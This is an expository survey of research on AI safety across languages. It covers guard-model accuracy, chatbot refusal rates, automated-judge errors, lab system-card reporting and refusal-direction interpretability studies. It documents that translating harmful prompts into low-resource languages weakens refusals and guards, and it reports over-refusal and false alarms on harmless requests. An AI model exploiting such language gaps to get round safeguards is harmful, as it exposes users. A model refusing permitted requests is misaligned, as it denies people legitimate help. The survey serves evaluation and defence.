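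Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the policies and conversations into the African languages. They scored the translations automatically and dropped any pair in which either the policy or the conversation scored below 70 out of 100, a cut-off they set with the help of four native speakers who each checked 20 pairs. The conversations scored well, but many policies did not. Igbo conversations averaged 92 and Igbo policies 43, so only 98 of 388 Igbo pairs remained. An eleventh language, Tumbuka, was dropped entirely. The final test has 2,307 pairs in African languages and 2,449 in English.

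Abdullahi and colleagues measured each model's F1 score in three conditions: everything in English, only the conversation in an African language, and both the conversation and the policy in an African language.

| Model | Type | All English | Conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | fixed rules | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | fixed rules | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
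| PolyGuard 7B | fixed rules | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | fixed rules | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard 8B | fixed rules | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | reads the policy | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | reads the policy | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | reads the policy | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 8B | general-purpose | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
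| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | general-purpose | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Guards with fixed rules apply harm categories learned in training, so they can fail even in English when a local rule falls outside those categories. Their low English scores are mostly due to that mismatch. Policy-reading guards and general-purpose models receive the rules along with the conversation, and the best of them make almost no errors in English, so their losses in other languages are easier to attribute to language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B loses 12 points when only the conversation changes language and another 7 when the policy does too. The translated conversations scored well, so bad translation probably doesn't explain the first loss, but it may explain some of the second.

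Qwen3Guard 8B loses 33 points here when the conversation is in an African language, compared with about one point between English and Arabic on PolyGuard's replies. Alibaba lists 119 supported languages, but 13 languages make up 94% of the guard's training examples. For most of the others, the guard depends on what the base model learned in pretraining.

If about half of the conversations break a rule, as the paired design implies, a guard that flagged everything would score about 67. PolyGuard scores below that in all three conditions, so its nearly constant scores are not evidence of robustness. CultureGuard, an Nvidia guard built for several languages and cultures, ends up at about 67, and the general-purpose Qwen model ends up only 5 points higher after scoring 98 in English.

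When both parts of each item were translated, the models that Abdullahi and colleagues compared in detail were wrong on 24% of Swahili items, 32% of Zulu, 42% of Luganda and 44% of Nyanja. Random guessing would be wrong on 50%. The Luganda figure is based on only 74 test items and the Nyanja figure on only 39.

Abdullahi and colleagues argue that larger models cope better because they have seen more of every language. But the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scores 26 points lower than the smaller one when everything is translated. They attribute this to heavy safety training, which they say tied the larger model too closely to English patterns. The general-purpose gpt-oss models lack that extra training but show the same reversal (64.6 for the 120B version and 75.4 for the 20B), so safety training can't be the whole reason.

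### The same policy in English and Farsi

Some guards grade text against a written policy, and the language of that policy might also matter. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai study by Pakzad and Nissani, tested this by changing the policy's language while keeping the answers the same. The study used 30 questions that asylum seekers, or the officials who interview them, might ask a chatbot, each with a human-checked Farsi translation. Three chatbots answered all 60 versions. Three guards then graded every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. The policy required, for instance, that answers take account of the risk of detention and recommend professional advice on legal and medical matters. Both versions of the policy had the same meaning, so the grades should have been the same.

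The guard Glider changed its grade by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 of the 180 answers. GPT-5-nano, which gave yes-or-no verdicts, reversed them for about 15% of answers. A third guard, FlowJudge, changed substantially in only 3 cases, but it gave nearly everything a high grade, with averages between 4.2 and 5.0 out of 5, which left little room for inconsistency.

FlowJudge graded more leniently than a bilingual human grader, and more so in Farsi. It scored Mistral Small's answers 1.2 points above the human in Farsi and 0.4 points above in English, so an unsafe answer would be more likely to get through in Farsi. Glider was stricter than the human, usually by a point or more, and sometimes criticised an answer for terms that did not appear in it. It did this more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi.

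False alarms did not always rise with Farsi, however. All 30 of Mistral Small's English answers passed according to the human grader's scores, but GPT-5-nano flagged 11 of them under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one. Some of those flags may have been justified, because an answer could pass with up to three violations. In one Farsi case, GPT-5-nano objected to an answer about phone searches at the Croatian border, apparently because it confused the asylum seeker's question with the chatbot's reply.

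The study is small, and one of the researchers did all the human grading. Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, so random variation may explain some of Glider's changes. GPT-5-nano ran repeatedly, so its reversals are harder to dismiss as random.

### False alarms

Most multilingual comparisons publish only F1, which doesn't show whether a guard is missing more harmful text or flagging more harmless text. *HaloGuard 2.0*, from November 2026, gives both counts for a small guard on PolyGuard's replies. The guard's F1 averages 83.1 over the 17 languages, five points above a Qwen3Guard model five times its size. It missed 360 harmful replies, about 7% of them, and flagged 1,482 harmless ones, about 6%. There were about four false alarms for every miss because harmless replies were much more common. The ratio would be higher in ordinary traffic, where a smaller share of text is harmful.

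The average also obscures the guard's poor performance in one language, Hindi. The guard missed 22.2% of harmful replies in Hindi (about 63 of 284) and 4.6% in English (about 13 of 284).

Two guards with nearly equal F1 can differ widely in how often they flag harmless text. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a new processor that also presents a family of multilingual guards, reports that one of these guards scored within a point of Qwen3Guard 4B at detecting harm, in English and across five other languages. But on one of the paper's false-alarm measures, the new guard flagged 9.8% of items, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate. The developers were testing their own product, so the exact margin deserves some caution.

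Some published results imply a rise in false alarms without giving the rate. In the UbuntuGuard test, CultureGuard missed a smaller share of violations in the African languages than in English, yet its F1 was 17 to 20 points lower there. Fewer misses alone would have raised F1, so precision must have dropped, meaning the guard flagged many more conversations that broke no rule. Used as a filter, it would block acceptable answers for Hausa or Zulu speakers.

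*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) comes closest to measuring both misses and false alarms by language. It tested guards that supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only converse, on matched items in English and five other languages. Averaged over five small general-purpose models, recall fell by about one percentage point in high-, medium- and low-resource languages alike. The false-alarm rate rose by 0.9 points in the low-resource pair, Swahili and Amharic. These small averages combine opposite changes in individual models. Nemotron Nano 9B lost 5.5 points of recall in the low-resource languages, while two smaller models became more inclined to block. One small model changed its verdict on about 11% of the items in both Swahili and Amharic.

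Two larger models in that study, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, did not shift in any group of languages. Every guard did worse in Turkish, a medium-resource language, than in German or French, and Turkish significantly raised false alarms in seven of them. Some guards did slightly worse in Turkish than in Swahili and Amharic, so the amount of text available in a language only roughly predicts how a guard will behave in it. Amharic was the only language in the study with a non-Latin script, so it is unclear how much of its effect came from the script and how much from the scarcity of text.

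## Does a model's own refusal weaken in other languages?

Some chatbots refuse harmful requests less reliably in Swahili or Javanese than in English, while others are least reliable in English. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes an early test, MultiJail, that used 315 English prompts translated into nine languages. In that test, chatbots gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 later models on the same prompts, and 6 of them failed most often in English.

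### Four explanations for one failure

Suppose a chatbot declines the question about the lock on a stranger's bike in English but answers its Swahili translation. A tester counts this as a failure, which raises the Swahili failure rate (the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer). The chatbot may be less safe in Swahili, but the translator may also have changed the question to one about the user's own lock, which is harmless to answer. Or the grader, usually another language model, may read Swahili poorly and mistake a warning about theft for advice on how to steal.

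The chatbot may also have misunderstood the question. Misunderstandings usually lower the failure rate, because an irrelevant answer is rarely harmful. A low failure rate in a language the chatbot barely understands is therefore weak evidence that its refusals work in that language.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, called item response theory, to pull some of these causes apart. An exam board uses it to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from a table of right and wrong answers. In this study the pupils are chatbots, the questions are harmful prompts, and a right answer is a safe one. The chance of a safe answer is

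P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general tendency to answer safely | model |
| δ | How much that tendency changes in this language | model and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | prompt |
| γ | Extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt | language |
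| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | prompt |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

For example, if a prompt has α = 1, a model has θ = 2 and every other term is zero, the chance of a safe answer is σ(2) = 0.88. If Swahili adds γ = 0.3 and this prompt adds τ = 1.2 in Swahili, the chance drops to σ(2 − 1.5) = σ(0.5) = 0.62. With γ alone it would have been 0.85, so most of the drop comes from this one prompt, and a developer should check its translation before retraining the model on Swahili.

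The same extra difficulty reduces a safer model's chance of giving a safe answer by less. With θ = 4, that chance falls from 0.98 to 0.92, a drop of 6 points instead of 26. Two models can therefore have very different gaps in raw failure rate between languages, even when the change of language adds the same difficulty for both.

The formula can't separate γ from τ by itself, because adding 0.5 to a language's γ and subtracting 0.5 from every τ in that language leaves every prediction unchanged. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and held τ close to zero for those prompts. They also assumed most other values of τ are small.

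They tested the choice of anchors on simulated data. It worked well when about as many prompts became harder in the other language as became easier. When half the prompts became harder and none became easier, it did worse than random anchors. In the real data, 59% of the estimated gaps are positive and 41% are negative, but those estimates depend on the anchors. The values of τ also change with the reference language, so the ranking of individual prompts is less certain than the results for whole models.

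The formula gives each model a single θ for all kinds of harm. The data support this for MultiJail, where models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others too. Support was only borderline for XSafety, a second set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism, but it could also arise if developers who train hard against one kind of harm tend to train hard against all of them.

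### Models that fail most in English

Zhang and colleagues ran the 16 models at up to four settings of randomness, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Most of the models were small, inexpensive versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

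| Family | Failure rate over all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. The GPT models fit the older pattern and often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. xAI's Grok models had the largest reversal, giving unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bangla ones. The gap was widest in the versions that answer without first reasoning in writing (35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bangla). The reasoning versions failed much less often in both languages (10.0% and 6.8%).

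English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations when Zhang and colleagues refitted the formula with each of the other nine languages as the reference, so the choice of English as the reference doesn't explain the result. They also repeated the test on XSafety, whose developers had used Google Translate. There, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but they were not the same 22, as eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it. Some of that change may be noise, because the XSafety test used only one answer per prompt. Still, a model that is least safe in English on one set of prompts may not be on another.

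Misunderstood prompts probably don't explain why Grok looked safer in Bangla. Zhang and colleagues had a second model check Grok's answers for signs of misunderstanding, such as a request for a translation or an unrelated reply. It found them in about 4% of Javanese answers, 2% of Swahili ones and under 1% of Bangla ones. Leaving those answers out raised the Javanese failure rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still 6 points below the English rate. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that failed most in English. Typically, the English answer complied in detail, while the one in a low-resource language was a short refusal.

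The cause of the reversal is unknown. The prompts may work best in English because English speakers wrote them. Zhang and colleagues argue that this effect should appear in every model family, but Gemini and GPT didn't show it on MultiJail. The researchers suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

A harder objection to answer is that the study measured only failures on prompts meant to be harmful. A chatbot that refuses more prompts of every kind in Bangla, including innocent questions, would get the same results as one that is better at recognising harm in Bangla. Mustafa and Wu describe a test, LinguaSafe, that measured both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. In Arabic and Thai, Claude gave fewer harmful answers than in English, but it also refused harmless requests more often. Without a matching set of harmless prompts, nobody can tell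 how much of Grok's advantage in Bangla comes from refusing more requests in general.

MultiJail contains some harmless prompts by accident. In one, the user asks how to stop criminals from making online purchases with the user's credit card. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. A model that refuses these prompts is scored as safe, though a user would call the refusal a mistake.

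### How much do bad translations explain?

Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic measures, and better translations had slightly smaller gaps (a correlation of about −0.10, which squares to 0.01). Native speakers also rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bangla, and their ratings correlated even more weakly with τ.

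These small correlations can hide a few very bad translations. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bangla, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and a question about selling illegal drugs became one about medicine. Both changes make the request sound more innocent, so a model has less reason to refuse it.

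One prompt can distort the results for a whole category of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft, and connect this to earlier evidence that models align physical concepts less well across languages than abstract ones. But the car prompt accounts for seven of the fifteen largest gaps they list. Among the hundred largest gaps, theft has an average τ of 4.0, which falls to about 2.1 without those seven entries. That is close to the figure for discrimination, which the study treats as an abstract harm. The evidence for a special weakness on theft therefore comes largely from one badly translated sentence. The average for weapons, 2.7, doesn't depend on that sentence in the same way.

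Some prompts had large gaps despite perfect translations. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural mismatch in 12. For example, a request for someone's US Social Security number may not seem like a privacy violation in a language whose speakers mostly live in countries without such numbers. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common this is.

Tokenization doesn't seem to explain the gaps for individual prompts either. The extra length of a translated prompt in tokens had almost no correlation with τ (0.01). Splitting words into fragments could still make a whole language harder, but the formula would include that effect in γ or δ rather than τ.

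Most of the differences between answers come from the model and the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues predicted one language's results from the other nine, the formula had no τ for that language and used only the model's general ability and the prompt's general difficulty. It still separated safe answers from unsafe ones with an AUC of 0.875. When the researchers held out scattered answers instead, adding τ raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.94.

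### Answers that change from one run to the next

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an unsafe answer on the next. Zhang and colleagues found that these mixed results were most common in Javanese, Bangla and Swahili and least common in English.

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a particular Javanese prompt 30% of the time. A tester who asks once has a 70% chance of recording the prompt as safe, while one who asks ten times has a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure. Over thousands of prompts, asking each one once still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it doesn't reliably identify which prompts fail, and it is less reliable for this in Javanese than in English.

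The safer models' responses also varied more between runs, while Grok failed more consistently. A model that nearly always refuses in English and sometimes refuses in Javanese may need only a little more safety training in Javanese, and one that fails on every run probably needs more. This is a guess, because the study did not retrain any models.

### A joint test by nine governments' institutes

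An automated judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. If the judge handles a language poorly, its mistakes look like differences in safety between languages. The best evidence on this comes from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). It reports a joint test led by Singapore's AI safety institute, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom as partners.

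The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and had native speakers check the translations. A third model judged every answer, and people then graded the same answers. The tests ran up to February 2025 on models from 2024, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between human and automated judges is more useful, though newer judges may well do better.

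Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. An answer could pass by refusing or by giving safe and relevant information. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language. They did worst at resisting attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. On privacy, however, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other about 14 points lower.

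Automated and human judges disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Disagreement between judge and humans |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 19% |
| Telugu | 15% |
| Mandarin | 11% |
| Farsi | 9% |
| French | 8% |
| Korean | 7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The amount of training text doesn't explain this order. Japanese has far more text online than Swahili but was the worst of the ten. Some of the difference may come from the human graders, because each institute used its own and some may have been stricter than others. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and one reviewer sometimes reversed an earlier decision when they saw the same answer again.

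Japan's institute published the most detailed comparison, covering 400 answers from each of two models. Its graders found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model, 40 of which the automated judge passed. They found 30 from the second, of which the judge passed 19. The judge never flagged an answer that the graders had accepted. Its verdicts alone would have given failure rates of 10% and 3%, compared with 20% and 8% from the graders. The graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the true difference could be larger.

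The judge's most common mistake across languages was to treat a warning at the start of an answer as enough, even when the answer then supplied the harmful content. In Farsi, it missed refusals that came later in the answer, even explicit ones. English refusals typically begin with "I cannot", but the Farsi ones often began with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem rude. In Swahili, the judge counted many more answers as refusals than the human graders did.

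A character's name may also affect the judge's verdict. Canada's institute described two versions of a story about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English version, in which the man had a Western name, and rejected the Farsi version, in which he had an Afghan name. This is a single example, and the language changed along with the name, so the name may not explain the different verdicts.

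The institutes also found cases where a simple count of safe answers would be misleading. Some French answers passed only because the model had misunderstood the instruction. One model replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts, so its Cantonese score partly reflects its behavior in English. On one set of Japanese prompts, 62% of a model's answers were in English.

### Could the judge have caused the English reversal?

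An automated judge that misses more failures outside English would make a chatbot look least safe in English. Grok's measured rate of unsafe answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bangla. If the real rates were equal and the judge caught every English failure, it must have missed about 44% of the Bangla ones. In the joint test, the judge missed 49% and 63% of the Japanese failures, so errors of that size do happen.

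Grading errors seem less likely in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Two of the researchers graded 300 answers themselves and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 in English and 0.73 in Bangla. But each language had only 30 answers, so one or two disputed answers can change these figures a lot. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bangla, but the researchers relied on Google Translate for the other languages. The stronger evidence is the 300 pairs the researchers read by hand, in which the refusals outside English were genuine.

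The choice of judge matters more for the size of a failure rate. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's failure rate on the same answers rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. The three judges in the study also disagreed more often on Javanese answers (16%) than on English ones (10%). A difference of 2 or 3 percentage points between two languages could therefore come from the judge alone.

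### What the available tests leave out

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 test sets published between 2019 and 2026, 27 of them on safety. Only 7 of the 27 focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 tests of general ability. Only five systematically measure how often a system rejects harmless content. Eighteen don't meaningfully account for dialect or language mixing, although many people write that way every day.

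These counts depend on one reviewer's judgement. A second reviewer rescored 12 of the sets on a three-point scale and gave the same score only 51% of the time. Agreement was particularly low on dialect. The two then tightened their definitions and revised the scores. The finding that few tests cover dialect probably holds, but the exact number could easily be a little different.

Mustafa and Wu describe an Indonesian test, IndoSafety, in which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. A test translated from formal English into formal Indonesian would have missed this. The joint test had a similar limitation in Farsi, because the translators used formal Farsi but people may well chat with a model in informal Farsi.

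Better translation is possible but takes work. LinguaSafe combined machine translation with rewriting by a language model and corrections by people. This cut the share of faulty translations from 71% to 12% in Bangla and from 36% to 3% in Malay. The questions were still written first in English and kept Western categories of harm. Writing questions from scratch in each language avoids that problem but takes more work. Building AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions.

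### What the laboratories report

AI companies test refusals in several languages, but the figures they publish often combine the languages. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results for harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds to each conversation), 96.34% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused 0.09% of the harmless requests. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, the figures were 98.54% and 0.47%. All these figures measure the model's own behaviour, without the classifiers that Anthropic adds in its products.

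Anthropic traces the model's slightly lower score compared with its predecessors to two subjects, illegal substances and disordered eating, but it doesn't break these results down by language, so one language could score well below the others. If each language had an equal share of the prompts and six of them scored 98%, the seventh could score only about 86% and the average would still be 96.34%. Bangla, Swahili and Javanese, where Zhang and colleagues saw the most changeable answers, are not among the seven languages.

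*Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 97.84% overall, with minimal differences between the same seven languages. This suggests that the gaps in widely used languages are now small for Anthropic's models, but the evidence is weak because the summary is secondhand and doesn't give figures for each language.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives a single number for safety across languages, a change of less than 0.2 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro. That number doesn't show how safe either model is in any particular language. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra likewise compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports safer responses to harmful requests and fewer unnecessary refusals. That improvement could be equal in every language or come mostly from English.

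## Do models fail to recognise harm in other languages, or recognise it and fail to refuse?

Suppose a model gives every prompt a harmfulness score and refuses any prompt that scores above 0. In English, harmful prompts score 2 on average and harmless ones score −2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model refuses 97.7% of the harmful prompts and 2.3% of the harmless ones.

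Two faults could make the model refuse fewer harmful prompts in another language. Every score could drop by 1.5, or the two groups' averages could move to 0.2 and −0.2, so the groups almost coincide.

| | Average score, harmful | Average score, harmless | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | −2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Scores shifted | 0.5 | −3.5 | 69.1% | 0.02% | 0.998 |
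| Separation lost | 0.2 | −0.2 | 57.9% | 42.1% | 0.61 |

A tester who sends only harmful prompts would see refusals fall whether the scores have shifted or the separation between harmful and harmless prompts is lost. If the scores have shifted, moving the threshold to −1.5 restores the English figures exactly. If the separation is lost, a threshold low enough to catch 97.7% of harmful prompts (−1.8) would also make the model refuse 94.5% of harmless ones. No other threshold is much better, because the total-variation limit keeps the average of the two error rates at 42% or more.

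If a model's harm scores are only shifted in another language, it still recognises harm but doesn't act on it, and a few labelled examples may be enough to reset the threshold. If the scores no longer separate harmful text from harmless text, the model probably has to learn more of the language. Researchers have looked for both faults in open models and disagree about which one explains the missing refusals. Their combined results suggest that some models lose part of their ability to recognise harm in Swahili and most of it in Amharic, and also fail to act on some of the harm they do recognise.

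### Computing a harmfulness score

Real models don't print a harmfulness score, so researchers compute one from the activations. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use a standard method. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activations at the last token of each prompt, at one chosen layer. They average the two groups separately, giving μ_H and μ_N, and subtract one average from the other. The harmfulness direction v is this difference, scaled to length 1, and a prompt's harmfulness score s(x) is its activations h(x) projected onto that direction:

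v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

For example, suppose a prompt's activations were two numbers instead of several thousand. If harmful prompts average (5, 4) and harmless ones (2, 0), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activations (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0. The harmful average scores 6.2 and the harmless average 1.2, so the new prompt is slightly nearer to the harmful group.

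Several of the studies below subtract the same two averages but call the result a "refusal direction". The name matters because a model could represent harm and produce refusals in different parts of its activations.

### What languages share inside a model

Language models represent many ideas similarly across languages. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), researchers copied some of a model's activations from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. This changed the concept in the model's output but not the language, so the copied activations carried a word's meaning separately from its language. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses a similar test to study how these shared representations emerge during training, and *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports shared representations of grammar in languages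 of very different types.

The sharing is strongest in the middle of the network. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, trained a simple classifier to identify a prompt's language from the activations of Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. It chose correctly among six languages 99.6% of the time at the first layer tested, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at the last layer, 18.

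Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether languages share a representation of harm. They used Google Translate to put harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, then computed a refusal direction for each language. The directions were roughly parallel. Intervening along one language's direction also changed refusals in the others, which is causal evidence that the languages share part of the refusal mechanism. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports a small set of shared pathways in models that transfer safety behaviour from high-resource languages to others.

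A shared direction doesn't guarantee equal refusal rates. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's average distance from prompts in its own group (a) with its average distance from prompts in the other group (b). The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all prompts. It is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

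English had the highest silhouette score in all three models, but the other scores don't fit the explanation well. In Llama, Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, although the model answered only 3.5% of harmful German prompts. Yoruba also scored higher than German in Qwen2.5 7B, at 0.29 compared with 0.24. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even when the groups are poorly separated. If so, the silhouette score is a poor test of whether a model can recognise harm.

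### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more and ran the same tests on Qwen2.5 14B.

| Language | Harmful prompts answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.05 |
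| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.07 |

Here, separation and refusal do decline together. Ivanova also tested how well the directions transfer between languages, measuring each one's causal effect as a share of the largest change in refusals still possible. On English prompts, the Belarusian direction produced 93% of the possible change, the Tajik one about 30% and the Bashkir one 1%. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusals in any language. This seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction produced about 63% of the possible change on Belarusian prompts.

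The weak directions may partly result from how Ivanova computed them. Ivanova used a procedure from Wang and colleagues that keeps only the harmful prompts a model is inclined to refuse. Qwen refused so few prompts in Bashkir and Tajik that little data may have been left to average.

How closely the directions for different languages line up also depends on the layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. The two lined up better at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik lined up with English at layers 20 to 25. A study of a single layer could therefore miss a signal that is present at other layers.

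Tajik is especially informative because it is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 67% of harmful prompts in Persian, while in Ivanova's test the larger 14B model refused only 8% in Tajik. The two studies graded answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 59 points. Qwen2.5 seems to lose much of its safety behaviour when a closely related language has a different script and less training text. Belarusian, by contrast, may benefit from its close relation to Russian, which has plenty of text online.

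Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages tested, checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Confidence in the translations was lowest for Bashkir, so bad translations may explain some of the Bashkir results.

### Refusals fall while the scores still separate

Aziz and colleagues extended the same set of prompts to 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource group, Gemma refused 70.3%, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%.

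The models still refused some prompts in the low-resource languages, including about 10% of harmless ones, compared with about 1% of harmless prompts in the high-resource languages. In Amharic, Qwen refused harmful prompts no more often than harmless ones (4.4% and 5.4%).

Aziz and colleagues then scored every prompt along a single direction computed from the ten high-resource languages combined. The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, which resembles the shift in the opening example.

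A causal test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness signal inside the models, refusals returned in many low-resource languages, although the models still answered some prompts. The signal needed more strengthening for prompts in low-resource languages than for prompts in high-resource ones.

The exact refusal rates are less certain than the AUC, because they depend on an automated judge, while the AUC uses only the labels on the prompts. Llama refused 57% of harmful Japanese prompts when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers, but about 95% when the guard model PolyGuard judged the same answers. People who checked 600 answers in the low-resource languages agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of them. Most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were answers it wrongly counted as refusals.

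A model may be able to detect harm in a language it hardly understands. Qwen scored 26.2% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Amharic, where guessing would give about 25%. That score alone doesn't rule out recognition of harm, because exam questions may be much harder than noticing that a request is about theft. Gemma, for example, scored only 28.9% in Swahili but refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts and only 1.0% of harmless ones.

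### Resetting the threshold with 32 examples

If the scores have only shifted, a small amount of labelled data should restore many refusals. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. Their system strengthened or weakened the model's harmfulness signal based on the classifier's output, without retraining the model.

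Across the six low-resource languages, the models' refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. This closed about half of the gap with high-resource languages. Including examples from low-resource languages mattered much more for Llama than for the other two models. Aziz and colleagues compare the models by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless prompts from the rate for harmful ones. Without the low-resource examples, the method raised this difference from 15 to 39 points in Qwen and from 60 to 76 in Gemma, but lowered it from 27 to 19 in Llama. Adding the examples raised Llama's difference to 42 points.

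The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma, 94% of them were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged but the model answered anyway. In Amharic, for example, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but Qwen still answered more than half of all harmful prompts. A better threshold would help Gemma, but it would not fix most of Qwen's failures, because the classifier had already flagged those prompts.

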